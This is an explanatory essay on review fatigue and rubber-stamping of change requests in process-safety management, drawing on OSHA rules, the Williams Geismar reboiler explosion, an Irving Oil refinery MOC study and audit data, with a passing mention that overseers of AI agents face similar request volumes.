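# Review fatigue and rubber-stamping when change requests outgrow their reviewers

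## What a change approval is meant to catch, and the limit on reviewers' time

Some risky work, such as swapping a chemical plant's valve for a different type or starting a university drug trial, cannot go ahead until someone with the relevant knowledge has reviewed and signed the plan. Rubber-stamping means approving such a request without an examination that could have found a serious fault in it. Review fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention after many similar, mostly sound requests. Rubber-stamping can happen in an office that gets one request a week, but it is more of a worry when requests increase without more reviewers to handle them. People who supervise AI agents now face this problem too, since software can produce requests far faster than anyone can read them.

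Hazardous plants review and approve changes to equipment, materials or procedures before making them, a process they call management of change (MOC). They do this because repairs and improvements can themselves cause accidents. For example, a new part installed to stop a leak may not withstand the pressure. In *Management of Change Reviews for Small Modifications*, the process-safety consultant Olsen (2022) says that a change that corrects one problem should not introduce another, and that the way to check is to have several specialists review it.

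The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace-safety regulator, requires management of change (MOC) at most plants that hold more than set quantities of listed chemicals or of flammable gases and liquids. Its 1992 regulation, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, exempts oil and gas drilling.

### One small change, from request to closure

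One of Olsen's examples is a very small plant change. A plant engineer at an oil and gas processing facility was leading the temporary replacement of a section of piping, using a proprietary connector fitting.

Before filing anything, an engineer has to decide whether the job counts as a change. The US rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. This is easy to misjudge. In another of Olsen's cases, a plant replaced obsolete pressure transmitters on a high-pressure gas line with new ones that covered the same operating range. Staff assumed, without a specialist's help, that the swap was in kind. But the new bodies had a different pressure rating, and several of them leaked.

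The connector did need a request. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* lists the contents of a typical request form: the purpose of the change, its technical basis, the safety considerations, the drawings and procedures that need revising, and the duration if the change is temporary.

Next someone screens the request to choose its reviewers, each of whom checks it for hazards in one field. Olsen's table lists more than two dozen possible reviews, from pumps to corrosion, and most small changes need only several of them. If the screener overlooks a field, nobody examines it. Process-safety hazards are often hard to spot from the request alone, so Olsen wants a skilled process-safety practitioner to sign that part of the screening.

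The plant engineer was a licensed mechanical engineer, but the connector request still went to the mechanical engineering group for hazard review because the group knew the device better. The review ensured that the fitting was installed only where it was allowed, that the plant coded and tracked it properly, and that its maximum time in service matched what engineers had recently learned. A competent engineer working alone could have missed any of these points. For a larger change, the review might be a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team examines what would happen if pressure, flow or temperature differed from the design.

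A review usually produces an action plan as well. For a temporary connector, the plan would cover marking up the drawings, briefing the operators and setting a removal date, with some tasks due before restart and others after.

Then an approver gives final permission to proceed. Approvers rely heavily on reviewers, because an approver who receives five specialist signatures can check that the right people signed but can hardly redo their work, and can't tell from a signature whether the signer ever opened the drawing.

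Before hazardous chemicals go back into the line, a pre-startup safety review confirms that the construction matches the design, that adequate procedures are in place and that the operators have finished their training. OSHA requires this review when a modification is significant enough to change the plant's process safety information, its file of data on chemicals, technology and equipment. The review is the last chance to find that a crew installed whatever parts the storeroom had rather than the ones the design specified. Crews still do this in many plants, according to *Managing Change* (2021), a white paper from Operational Sustainability, which sells software for managing changes.

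At closure, staff finish the remaining tasks, correct the official drawings and either remove any temporary part or seek approval to keep it. OSHA's guidance warns that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, and that they tend to become permanent when nobody monitors the time limit. Many companies aim to update drawings within 90 days of start-up, but Operational Sustainability reports that some updates take two to three years. In the meantime, anyone reviewing the next change to that equipment may be working from an outdated drawing.

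### What the US rule requires, and what it leaves open

Paragraph (l) of the OSHA rule, cited as 29 CFR 1910.119(l), obliges employers to have written procedures for managing change. Those procedures must ensure that staff address five matters "prior to any change":

- the technical basis for the change
- its impact on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period necessary for the change
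- the authorization requirements

Employers must also inform and train affected workers before the process restarts, and update the safety information and operating procedures where the change alters them.

The rule requires employers to begin investigating a serious incident within 48 hours, revalidate each hazard analysis at least every five years and certify their compliance at least every three years. But it sets no minimum review time for change requests and no limit on how many one reviewer may handle. The "time period" listed in paragraph (l) refers to the change itself, not how long the review should take.

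The employer largely decides how deep the examination goes. OSHA's guidance suggests that a checklist reviewed by an authorized person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may call for a hazard evaluation and approvals from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. Olsen is warier of shortcuts and holds that changes of all sizes need the same basic process, but her screening step spares small changes most of the specialist reviews. Under either approach, someone must correctly judge whether a change is small, which also takes reviewers' time. OSHA's guidance gives the example of a valve changed from steel to brass, a subtle alteration that could still require new operating procedures.

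### Committees that approve research

At research institutions, the reviewer is a committee, the institutional review board (IRB), rather than the specialists a plant uses. The IRB must approve research on human subjects before it begins. UNC's *§46.109* (2023) reproduces the federal regulation that allows a board to approve a study, require modifications as a condition of approval, or disapprove it.

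An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews research with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material that scientists have combined in the laboratory. At many institutions, it also reviews other biological hazards. The current National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines, which KUMC's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) Committee Membership* quotes, call for at least five members, two of them from outside the institution.

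These committees are often short of meeting time. The Food and Drug Administration's rule (eCFR) requires a majority of the board to meet and a majority of those present to approve a study, unless it qualifies for expedited review. Biosafety committees have even less flexibility, because the current guidelines do not let one member approve research on the committee's behalf, according to NIH's comparison of present and proposed rules (2026). The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would allow this for some lower-risk work, but it would also extend the committees' remit from recombinant DNA to biohazards in general.

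### Review capacity and the 81st request

Review capacity is the number of requests that the available reviewers can examine properly in a given period. Suppose a plant's reviewers have 40 hours a month for the task and a proper examination takes 30 minutes. Then

$$\text{capacity} = \frac{40 \text{ hours}}{0.5 \text{ hours per request}} = 80 \text{ requests a month.}$$

Operational Sustainability, a vendor, estimates that a typical petrochemical plant or refinery has 200 to 2,000 MOCs a year, or roughly 17 to 167 a month. The number varies with what each plant counts as a change, but the upper end is about double the capacity in the example.

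The example also makes favorable assumptions. If each request needs 30 minutes from each of four specialists, it takes two hours of reviewers' time, and capacity drops to 20 requests. Specialists also cannot stand in for one another. If every request must pass a single process-safety engineer who has six hours a month to spare, the plant can properly examine only 12 requests a month, however many electrical engineers are free.

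So what happens to the 81st request?

Requests that reviewers don't have time to examine can wait. If 100 requests arrive each month and reviewers decide 80, the backlog grows by 20 a month and reaches 240 after a year, which is three months' work. Waiting lets reviewers keep examining each request properly, and Olsen counts slowing things down among the purposes of management of change (MOC). But some of the waiting changes are safety repairs, and the people who need the others will press for a decision.

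Reviewers can instead handle the extra requests by spending less time on each. At 100 requests they have 24 minutes for each, and at 160 they have 15. With less time they generally find fewer faults, but the completed forms look the same as before, and the plant's managers see a department keeping up with its work.

The requester may also make the change without approval and collect the signature later, which is called after-the-fact approval. Operational Sustainability says audits of capital projects commonly find crews already installing equipment when the MOC has not been reviewed or approved. By then, a reviewer who objects is asking for that work to be torn out, so the easiest course is to sign.

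Finally, the requester can look for an easier route or a more lenient reviewer. The white paper compares the "temporary" category to a laundry basket, because temporary changes are easier to put through than permanent ones. Calling the job a replacement in kind avoids review altogether. The choice of assessor can matter just as much. Operational Sustainability warns that where a plant has no structured way of rating risk, one change may get a full HAZOP while an identical one goes straight to installation.

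Only the first of these outcomes lengthens the queue. A plant with no backlog may have enough reviewers, but its reviewers may also be rushing, or its engineers may have stopped submitting requests. Operational Sustainability treats a very low count as a warning because a refinery that processes 100,000 barrels a day but files only 50 MOCs a year has probably pushed engineers to make changes without filing them.

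### Why a high approval rate proves little

If reviewers approve 98 per cent of change requests, they may be rubber-stamping them, or most of the requests may be sound. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell which.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching faults. If 20 of 1,000 requests contain a serious fault, a perfect reviewer sends back those 20 and approves 98 per cent. A reviewer who reads nothing and sends back 20 at random also approves 98 per cent, but on average stops fewer than one of the faulty requests. A reviewer who signs everything approves 100 per cent, only two percentage points more than the perfect reviewer.

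Revisions make the approval rate even harder to interpret. An IRB might send half its studies back for changes and eventually approve them all, so its final approval rate would be 100 per cent despite a great deal of work. Requesters who expect close scrutiny may also drop their weaker ideas before filing them, leaving a strict reviewer with less to reject.

Time per item is more informative. If reviewers signed 160 requests in a month and had 40 hours for the job, they spent an average of at most 15 minutes on each, whatever the forms record. This average limits how much attention the requests could have received, but it doesn't show how good that attention was. An experienced engineer may need only five minutes for a familiar pump, while a request left open on a screen all afternoon may have received no attention.

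The share of requests that reviewers return with questions is some evidence that they read the requests. Reviewers are examining a change when they ask whether a fitting can take the line's full pressure, but asking for a missing date is clerical work.

The most direct measure is the catch rate, the share of faulty requests that review stops. Nobody can calculate it from ordinary records, because the number of faults that reviewers missed is unknown. A seeded test places deliberately faulty requests among real ones and counts how many the reviewers stop. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, and the organisers have to withdraw any that pass review before a crew acts on them. Small tests are also imprecise. If reviewers stop 14 of 20 planted faults, the estimate is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent.

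People ultimately care about whether approved changes cause harm, but harm is a slow and noisy routine measure of review quality. Many bad approvals never hurt anyone, because a relief valve works or the pre-startup check finds the mismatch. Two accidents at a plant in ten years are too few to show whether last month's reviews were any good. Investigators can still learn from a single accident by taking the signed form, working out what a proper examination of the change would have found, and checking whether anyone did one.

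## Williams Geismar and other Chemical Safety Board cases of signed but unexamined changes

On 13 June 2013, a heat exchanger burst at the Williams Olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana. The explosion killed two employees, and 167 other people reported injuries. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that cannot issue fines, investigated the accident. Its report, *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), traces the explosion to valves that Williams had installed 12 years earlier, and reproduces parts of the forms that reviewers filled in for the valves.

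### How a sensible improvement removed a safeguard

The plant makes ethylene and propylene. One of its distillation columns separates propylene from propane, and two heat exchangers called reboilers, A and B, supply the heat. Hot water runs through about 3,000 tubes inside each reboiler, and liquid propane boils in the shell around them. The original 1967 design had no valves between the reboilers and the column, so a relief device on top of the column protected the reboilers too.

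The hot water carried tar, which slowly clogged the reboiler tubes, and operators had to stop the column to clean them. Williams worked out that the column could run on one reboiler at a time. In 2000 its managers approved $270,000 for valves on six heat exchangers, including the column's two reboilers. Crews could then close off one reboiler, clean it and leave it on standby while the other kept running. But closing the valves on a reboiler's propane side also cut that reboiler off from the relief device.

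That matters because liquid propane expands a great deal when it warms up. The CSB put its density at 30.89 pounds per cubic foot at 77 °F and 20.22 at 187 °F, the temperature of the hot water. So if liquid fills at least

$$\frac{20.22}{30.89} \approx 65.5\%$$

of a closed shell at the lower temperature, it fills the whole shell at the higher one. Any further heating drives the pressure up steeply, because the liquid has nowhere to go. For a shell already full of liquid, the investigators calculated a theoretical pressure of about 5,000 pounds per square inch. The maximum allowable pressure was 300, and they estimate that Reboiler B failed somewhere between 674 and 1,212.

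Anyone could have seen the danger in 2001 without these figures by asking what would happen if someone turned on the hot water while the propane valves were shut. The CSB points out that overpressure is a typical hazard for any pressure vessel.

### The forms of 2001

Crews installed the valves while the unit was shut down from 4 January to 20 February 2001. Staff carried out the pre-startup safety review on 1 February. Nobody opened the MOC request until 2 March, when the plant was already running with the new valves, and it was not approved until 6 April, 45 days after the shutdown ended.

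This after-the-fact approval also weakened the pre-startup review, because on 1 February there was no approved design to compare the new valves with. The CSB concluded that Williams did the MOC to satisfy the regulation rather than to find hazards.

Six departments reviewed the request: operations, maintenance, technical, environmental, safety and project engineering. Their managers answered checklist questions with "yes", "no" or "n/a". One question concerned car seals, which lock a valve open or closed so that an unauthorized person cannot move it. At least four of the answers were wrong.

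| Reviewers' answer | What the CSB found |
|---|---|
| The valves did not need car seals. | The reboilers needed either a valve locked open to the relief device or relief valves of their own. |
| Existing operating procedures were adequate. | No procedure covered switching these reboilers. The generic one, last revised in 1996, assumed that the propane was inside the tubes. |
| The change did not need a process hazard analysis. | A formal analysis would have been the best opportunity to find the hazard. |
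| The valves met all codes and standards, or the question did not apply. | Without overpressure protection, the installation fell short of industry codes. |

The managers evidently gave the change some thought. Their answers dealt largely with the paperwork and inspections that the new valves would need. These were reasonable concerns, but the managers did not consider how closing a valve would affect the vessel behind it. The checklist may have made that easier to miss, because the only overpressure protection it listed was a car seal. A manager could decide that the valves needed no seal without deciding what would protect the reboiler instead. Someone could therefore complete such a form conscientiously without carrying out an examination that could have found the fault.

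The pre-startup form had 21 questions and an instruction to circle the appropriate response. Management approved it even though reviewers had left several key questions blank, including whether anyone had completed a process hazard analysis, whether operators had received training, and whether the relief valves were lined up and the block valves sealed open. Reviewers had also answered "yes" when asked whether procedures were available for new and modified equipment, although nobody had written any for starting up the altered reboilers.

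The management of change (MOC) checklist was approved with answers missing, which any reader could have noticed without the engineering knowledge needed to spot a wrong answer. Whoever approved it either did not read it or did not think the missing answers mattered.

### Later checks that relied on the earlier ones

After installing the valves, Williams carried out three process hazard analyses of this part of the plant, each another chance to correct the mistake.

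In the first, done in 2001, the team considered what would happen if someone closed the reboiler valves when they should be open, and predicted only a minor process upset. The team also noticed that the official drawings did not show the new valves and asked for an update, which the MOC should already have required.

The 2006 team recognized that the reboilers might not have enough relief and could overpressurize, and it recommended that Williams consider locking open at least one valve on each. But the outside facilitator who led the analysis believed that both reboilers ran at the same time. One was normally on standby, so following the recommendation would have meant leaving an idle vessel open to the process and full of propane, which would have been unusual. Staff sealed open a valve on the running reboiler only. In January 2010, the company's tracking system showed the action as complete.

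Fitting the seal was a change that required an MOC and a pre-startup review. Williams did neither, and the CSB thinks this was probably because key operations staff did not understand that the job needed an MOC. Somebody checking the equipment before startup could have seen that Reboiler B had no seal.

In 2008, an engineer at a firm Williams had hired to check the size of its relief valves found the problem again and reported that the reboilers lacked adequate protection. She also emailed a Williams project engineer two ways to fix it. Williams reasoned that the plan from 2006 would deal with the hazard, so it did not open a new action item. That same year, a heat exchanger at a Goodyear plant in Houston exploded after it was heated with no open path to its relief device. The explosion killed one person and injured six.

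By the third analysis, in 2011, the records listed sealed-open valves on both reboilers. The team accepted this without inspecting the valves, rated overpressure as "improbable" and recommended only a correction to the drawing. The employee who kept the engineering records then noticed that the plant's list of car seals covered only the reboiler in service. In May 2012 this employee emailed the process-safety coordinator about this and noted it on the drawing. The drawing now described the unsafe arrangement correctly, and management approved the recommendation as complete.

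Wrongly marking the action "complete" probably did more damage than leaving it overdue would have. If the item had still been open, the 2011 team would have known that the reboilers lacked protection. Instead, the team counted the seals as a safeguard, and its signed analysis repeated the error.

In February 2012, crews serviced Reboiler B and left it on standby, reportedly full of nitrogen. Over the next 16 months, propane got into the shell through a leaking valve, a valve someone opened by mistake, or some other route the investigators could not identify. Nobody knew it was there because the shell had no pressure gauge.

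On the morning of the explosion, staff noticed that the flow of hot water had dropped. An operations supervisor investigated, suspected that Reboiler A had clogged, and tried to see the operations manager about switching to Reboiler B. The manager was not available, and the supervisor returned to the unit. The CSB concluded that at 8:33 the supervisor probably opened the hot-water valves on Reboiler B, whose propane valves were still shut. The reboiler burst about three minutes later. One operator died at the scene and the supervisor died the next day. The plant stayed shut for 18 months.

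### Weak culture or too little time?

The CSB blamed the plant's weak process-safety culture, a term it uses for both the quality of written safety programs and how well people at every level carry them out. The CSB (2016) tied the late MOC and the incomplete pre-startup form to that culture when it announced its findings. Vanessa Allen Sutherland, the chairperson at the time, said that most of the accidents the agency investigates could have been prevented if the facility had made safety culture a top priority.

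The case study does not attribute any of the bad approvals to overwork. It gives no figures for the change requests the plant handled in 2001, the hours its reviewers had for them, or any backlog. The reviewers may still have been short of time, but without such evidence Williams Geismar, one of the best-documented failures of change review, does not show that rising volume causes rubber-stamping.

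The details also suggest that more time would not have fixed everything. Management had approved the money for the valves the year before, so this was not an emergency repair, and there was time to file a request. The MOC then stayed open for five weeks, though it's unclear how much time anyone spent on it. Sending back a form with blank answers takes very little time. An extra reviewer could not have examined the car-seal change, because nobody submitted it. A plant can evidently rubber-stamp a dangerous change without a flood of requests, so a bad approval alone doesn't show that reviewers had too many requests to handle.

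The CSB treats incomplete forms as a sign of weak culture and then uses weak culture to explain the incomplete forms, which doesn't tell us why people at Geismar behaved as they did. They may have thought the review was pointless, feared delaying the start-up, or had 30 other changes to review. Any of these would have left much the same paperwork.

Industry guidance tends to attribute authorization problems to safety culture before anyone has investigated. The case study quotes a 2008 guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which publishes good-practice books for the industry. According to the guide, difficulty in getting all the authorizations before a change goes ahead indicates, above all, a potential problem with safety culture. A shortage of reviewers would cause the same difficulty, so an investigator who follows the guide could attribute an overload problem to culture without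 counting the requests.

Williams took about three and a half years to close the 2006 action on the car seals, a delay the CSB called excessive. This looks a little like overload, but one late action could equally reflect low priority, and the investigators did not report how many other actions the same people had to finish. To tell which it was, they would have needed the number of requests each month and the time each reviewer spent on them. Future investigations could collect both fairly easily where a plant uses electronic forms.

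### Group review, and the attempt to measure quality

After the explosion, Williams took two steps that bear on how it reviews changes. One was to fit a relief valve to the shell of each reboiler, so that safety no longer depended on someone having sealed the right valve. More reliable equipment reduces the harm a careless approval can do. According to industry figures in the case study, a relief valve is available 99 per cent of the time and a car seal 90 per cent, so a car seal is about ten times as likely to fail when needed.

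The company also replaced its one-at-a-time reviews with group discussions. Previously, an MOC passed from desk to desk in a green folder, and a reviewer with a question had to track down whoever had seen it earlier. Now every department sends someone to a meeting to discuss the request. A technical employee told the CSB that one person's question often prompts another, and that the group can refer a difficult change for a full hazard and operability study. Staff now email the whole plant when an MOC is approved, so crews can check before they start work.

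Meetings are probably an improvement for a change like the 2001 valves, where the danger lay between departments. They also make it harder to sign without reading, because everyone is in the room while the group discusses the form. But if six people spend half an hour on each request, a plant with 40 reviewer-hours a month can handle only 13. The old system may have been slow, but it let a busy manager spend only two minutes on a folder. A plant that switches to meetings without adding hours or reducing requests could end up rushing the meetings in the same way.

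The evidence that group review works better at Geismar comes from employees' descriptions and the Center for Chemical Process Safety's advice in favor of team reviews. Neither includes the share of problems reviewers caught before or after the switch.

The CSB recommended that Williams track whether staff file an MOC for every change that needs one, and how complete and how good each review is. At Geismar, comparing completed jobs with the list of MOCs could have exposed the unreviewed car seal, and checking forms for completeness would have shown that the pre-startup form was unfinished. Neither check would have caught the wrong answers in the 2001 MOC, because neither tests whether answers are correct.

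Review quality is much harder to measure. According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2017), Williams replied in April 2017 that it had introduced 20 metrics, some of them from industry guides, and sent sample reports from its software. The board voted in June to close the recommendation as acceptable. Unfortunately, the summary does not list the metrics or explain how any of them distinguishes a good review from a bad one, though a working measure of review quality would have been useful well beyond this olefins plant.

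Another recommendation comes closer to testing the quality of reviews. The CSB wanted an expert from outside the site to lead an assessment of the plant's safety programs at least every three years, including a detailed look at past MOC and pre-startup forms. An expert who reads the old forms properly is in effect redoing some of the reviews, and can count the faults the first reviewers missed. The count would be incomplete, because the expert will miss some too, but it would be based on the substance of the changes rather than on whether the boxes were ticked.

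Williams also surveyed its staff about safety culture. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* on that recommendation lists seven action items from the survey and a new procedure for repeating it at least every five years. A survey can show whether employees feel free to object to a change, but not whether they would notice a dangerous one.

### The 2026 proposal to loosen the accident-prevention rules

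Many US chemical plants must follow the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program as well as OSHA's safety rules. The EPA program also protects people who live near the plants. EPA's *Fact Sheet* puts the number of facilities covered at about 11,500. Like OSHA's rule, the program requires plants to review the safety impact of a change before they make it.

On 24 February 2026, EPA proposed to undo much of a 2024 expansion of its Risk Management Program. The proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), would not amend the management-of-change (MOC) clause, but it would weaken some of the arrangements that might reveal a bad approval afterwards. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described it as a proposed rule.

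The 2024 rule requires a facility that has had one reportable accident to hire an independent auditor for its next compliance audit. EPA offered two alternatives: drop this requirement, or apply it only after two accidents within five years and let it expire after ten years.

The CSB (2026) opposed both of EPA's alternatives in comments dated 5 May. It wrote that companies' internal audits often miss systematic deficiencies, citing Honeywell's plant, also in Geismar. Honeywell audited the plant itself in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. A release of hydrogen fluoride killed an employee there in October 2021, a reboiler exploded in January 2023, and another release seriously injured a contract worker in June 2024. If the 2024 rule had applied at the time, the first accident would have required the 2023 audit to be independent. EPA's second alternative would not have required an independent audit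 until 2026.

The CSB thinks an independent audit could have prevented the 2024 accident. This is a guess, since no such audit took place, and the comments do not link the three accidents to bad MOC reviews. But the general worry fits what happened at Williams, where employees trusted each other's records for years and the clearest warning came from a contractor.

The proposal would also stop requiring companies to consult employees about how to act on recommendations from hazard analyses, audits and accident investigations. EPA considers the requirement redundant because someone who knows the process must already take part in those exercises. The CSB replied that employees can help write a recommendation and then have no say in what the company does with it. The 2006 recommendation at Williams went wrong when the company acted on it. An operator who knew that one reboiler was always on standby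 might have asked which valve the seal was supposed to go on.

Approval requirements can also get in the way of safety, as in one case from the same comments. Operators at Kuraray's plant in Pasadena could have opened an emergency valve to send flammable ethylene to a flare, but first they had to fill in a form, get a supervisor's permission and remove two physical barriers. The ethylene went into the open air instead, where it ignited and injured several employees. The CSB used the case to argue against EPA's plan to remove a requirement that certain employees have the authority to stop unsafe work.

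EPA justifies the cuts partly by saying that no specific data show the requirements reduce accidents, and it estimates that the cuts would save about $235 million to $242 million a year. The CSB replied that if EPA removes the requirements before industry has fully implemented them, nobody will be able to find out whether they work.

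## A refinery with 500 changes a quarter, and what process-safety audits find

The investigators at Williams Geismar did not report how many change requests the plant's reviewers had to handle. *Keys to Avoid Making A Dog's Breakfast Out of Your MOC System* (Tew, Waugh and colleagues, 2014) reports about 500 MOCs a quarter at Irving Oil's refinery in Saint John, New Brunswick, and calls that typical for a refinery of its size. The paper also gives a frank list of what went wrong in the refinery's reviews. Two of its four authors worked for Irving and the other two for a consultancy, Process Improvement Institute.

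Five hundred changes a quarter is 2,000 a year, the top of the range that Operational Sustainability gives for refineries and petrochemical plants. That is almost eight new requests every working day.

### Eight steps and 28 kinds of reviewer

Irving has run its MOCs on software since 2011. Each request goes through eight steps:

1. Someone who wants a change files a request.
2. An initial approver agrees that the idea is worth developing, decides whether it needs a formal hazard assessment, and names a "change owner" to see it through.
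3. The change owner classifies the change (equipment, chemicals, process control and so on) and fills in the forms for that type.
4. The owner picks reviewers from a table that matches types of change to fields of expertise.
5. The reviewers look for hazards and propose ways to reduce them.
6. The owner turns their comments into an action plan and reassesses the risk.
7. A final approver checks the plan and decides whether the change can go ahead.
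8. The owner gets the change made, arranges the pre-startup review, has staff update the documents and closes the request.

There were 28 reviewer disciplines, and owners could add more reviewers if they thought a change needed it. But the work was spread unevenly, because certain people were the right experts for most of the changes. Tew and colleagues write that overloading these people can cause both rubber-stamping and a backlog.

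Suppose one expert has to review half of the requests. That is 250 a quarter, or about four every working day. If each review takes 30 minutes, they add nearly two hours a day to the expert's ordinary job.

This is one of the few places where people who run a change system say outright that high volume leads to bad reviews. But they give the point only two sentences, and don't report how many requests the busiest experts handled, how long they took, or whether they missed more problems than their colleagues did. The claim is the informed opinion of people who watched the system every day rather than a measurement. Irving could probably have tested it with data from its own software, for example by checking whether experts sent back a smaller share of requests in their busiest weeks.

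### Requests that reached the wrong people

Many of the problems at Saint John began before any expert saw the request. Tew and colleagues credit the staff with recognizing when a change needs an MOC. But the refinery had no formal monthly check of work orders and logbooks for unfiled changes, so staff could not tell how many they were missing.

Some people filed ordinary changes as emergencies, which got them approved quickly. The authors attribute this to confusion about what a true emergency is. Emergency changes were supposed to be rare, and staff had 24 hours to either complete all the normal MOC requirements or restore the equipment to its original state. The authors note that in practice it is difficult to stop a change once a crew has started on it.

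At the second step, initial approvers often ignored the checklist for deciding whether a change needed a formal hazard assessment, so some changes that needed an assessment did not get one. The refinery would have struggled to do all of these assessments, because only a few employees were trained to lead a HAZOP or a similar study. Irving was hiring consultants to fill the gap. Giving the subject experts more time would not have fixed this shortage.

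Change owners often chose the wrong type of change, or chose one type when several applied. The type determined who reviewed the request, so it could miss the person most likely to see the danger. In some cases, staff deliberately avoided sending MOCs to people they knew might not support the change. The refinery's MOC coordinator watched for this and reported it to the leadership team.

Avoiding strict reviewers does harm beyond the individual cases. It can shift work to lenient reviewers, who may already be busy, and it makes the approval figures look better because the people most likely to object aren't asked to review.

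### Approvals that ignored the review

Reviewers had an optional checklist of things to consider, but they usually did not use it. They also rarely attached supporting information, so a signed review recorded little of what the expert had considered.

When reviewers judged that a change carried an intolerable risk, they often left out how bad the consequences might be and how likely they were. The owner then knew that something was wrong but not what to fix. Some reviewers also thought their job was to approve the change rather than examine its risks.

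The next two steps, the action plan and final approval, were worse. Many owners skipped the action plan, and they often did not address reviewers' concerns. Final approvers sometimes approved changes that the wrong people had reviewed, that had no action plan, or that carried intolerable risks. Tew and colleagues say that final approvers were not reading the reviews and the action plan before they approved.

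The approvals given despite intolerable risk are probably the most serious failure in the paper. An expert had found a problem, and the refinery went ahead without documenting an adequate way to reduce the risk. More time for reviewers would not have fixed this. If reviewers think they are approving the change, and approvers assume the reviewers have settled the matter, it is possible that nobody makes the decision.

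Crews also made some changes before anyone had approved them, and staff then cancelled or closed the MOC because the job was done. This is worse than late approval, because a late reviewer might still notice that a new valve is dangerous. The paper recommends that staff review these changes even after the work is done.

The paper mostly uses "often", "sometimes" and "many" to describe how frequent these problems were. It is slightly more specific on two points, reporting that reviewers left the checklist unused the majority of the time and that the majority of MOCs had no follow-up tasks assigned to anyone. It gives no rates for the dangerous failures. With 500 requests a quarter, "sometimes" approving an intolerable risk could mean two cases or fifty.

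### Why new software did not fix the reviews

Moving from paper to software did make requests easier to track. Laughland (2018), a process-safety consultant at ABB, writes in *Practical experience with Management of Change* that the most common problem with paper systems is forms getting lost between offices. With the software, staff at Saint John could look up the status of any change instead of hunting for the form on someone's desk.

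But Irving changed little else about the process. It added the tools that people thought were missing, such as checklists, and assumed that staff would use them. Looking back, Tew and colleagues conclude that the paper system had failed for lack of accountability and enforcement, not for lack of tools. The software also enforced very little, so users could skip steps and still move a request along.

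Irving planned to close the gaps by making more of the process compulsory.

| What the software allowed | What Irving planned |
|---|---|
| Owners could leave out the specific type of change. | The field becomes mandatory. |
| Owners could assign reviewers before the formal hazard assessment was finished. | Where a change needs an assessment, the software blocks this step until someone attaches it. |
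| Reviewers could leave the checklist blank. | Every reviewer must complete it, and process-safety staff can audit the answers. |
| Reviewers could call a risk intolerable without explaining it. | They must enter its consequence and likelihood, and the highest risk carries over to the action plan. |

These are sensible fixes for missing information, but I expect them to do much less for the quality of what people enter. The Geismar managers answered their checklist questions and got several badly wrong. *Auditing MOC* (2018), the abstract of a conference talk on several years of audits, reports that companies' own quality checks often verify only that someone ticked certain boxes at the right time. It also warns that electronic workflows can leave reviewers working in isolation, the opposite of the group meetings Williams adopted after the explosion.

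Mandatory fields also take time. If the new checklist adds five minutes to each review, an expert with 250 requests a quarter needs about 21 more hours. A hurried expert can finish the checklist much faster by ticking everything, and the record will then look better than it did before the checklist was added.

Two other plans would do more for review capacity. Irving told reviewers to refuse any request that lacked the information needed to identify its risks. Refusing a request might take a minute instead of half an hour. Irving also planned to train people in each process area to lead hazard assessments. But the listed improvements don't include adding subject experts or sending fewer requests to the busiest ones.

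The refinery's indicators have a similar gap. It was already counting temporary changes, emergency changes, and changes of either kind that had passed their time limit. It was developing three more:

- MOCs approved with an intolerable risk identified
- MOCs approved without an action plan
- MOCs closed without anyone having been assigned the follow-up work

These are good indicators because software can count them and a well-run plant should have almost none. Their main weakness is that a reviewer under pressure can keep the intolerable-risk count at zero by calling the risk tolerable. Tew and colleagues also suggest counting unapproved changes, late closures, and temporary changes due to expire within 14, 30 or 60 days. Although their paper names overload as a cause of rubber-stamping, none of its indicators measures how many requests each reviewer receives or how long a request waits for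 review.

### One hundred changes a month, approved afterwards

*E.25*, a short training case on the hydrogen-safety website H2tools, describes a large, unnamed facility that handled about 100 MOCs a month. One manager ran the MOC program and was also directly responsible for several other parts of the safety system and deeply involved in the rest.

An audit found several MOCs that were approved after the physical change had been made. In interviews, the manager and others were not very concerned about this, and it had apparently been normal for years. People there generally believed that an MOC was satisfactory if its documentation was complete.

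If the purpose of an MOC is to complete the file, a late signature does no harm because the file ends up looking the same. Staff also have little reason to worry about being overloaded, since a manager with 100 MOCs a month can catch up later. But if the purpose is to find hazards before a crew cuts into a pipe, that manager will struggle badly to review them all in time.

The case gives general advice, about a questioning culture and process reviews, on how a facility can handle so many changes and still treat each one with an "appropriate sense of vulnerability". It doesn't show that the 100 requests caused the late approvals, and "several" late MOCs out of roughly 1,200 a year might be a small share. The habit of late approval could have started in a year with few requests and continued because no accident followed. The page also reports that only 37 per cent of survey respondents considered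 management of change a strength of their organization, but it doesn't describe the respondents.

Laughland suggests one way companies may cause the overload themselves. Staff he interviewed commonly complained that MOC systems were bureaucratic and needed signatures from too many departments. He thinks some companies may have added signatories because they doubted their own people's competence. Each extra signature takes someone's review time, and if the signer adds no real expertise, it lengthens the process without making the change any safer. He worries that people who find the system too slow will go around it.

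### What inspectors' numbers show

Laughland reproduces the best national figures, which come from OSHA's inspections of US refineries between 2007 and 2011. Management of change (MOC) accounted for 92 citations, or 9.0 per cent of the total, compared with 198 for equipment maintenance and inspection. He also gives an average of 11.2 violations per inspection. If that average counts the same citations, there were about 90 inspections, with roughly one MOC citation each on average.

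Of the 92 citations, 39 were for not having an MOC procedure or not using it. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017) lists changes that refineries made without an MOC, such as installing a bypass around a control valve, changing an alarm setting, and putting up a light wood or metal shed near a hydrocracker, a unit that processes oil with hydrogen. Some employers also failed to set time limits for temporary changes, or exceeded the limits they set.

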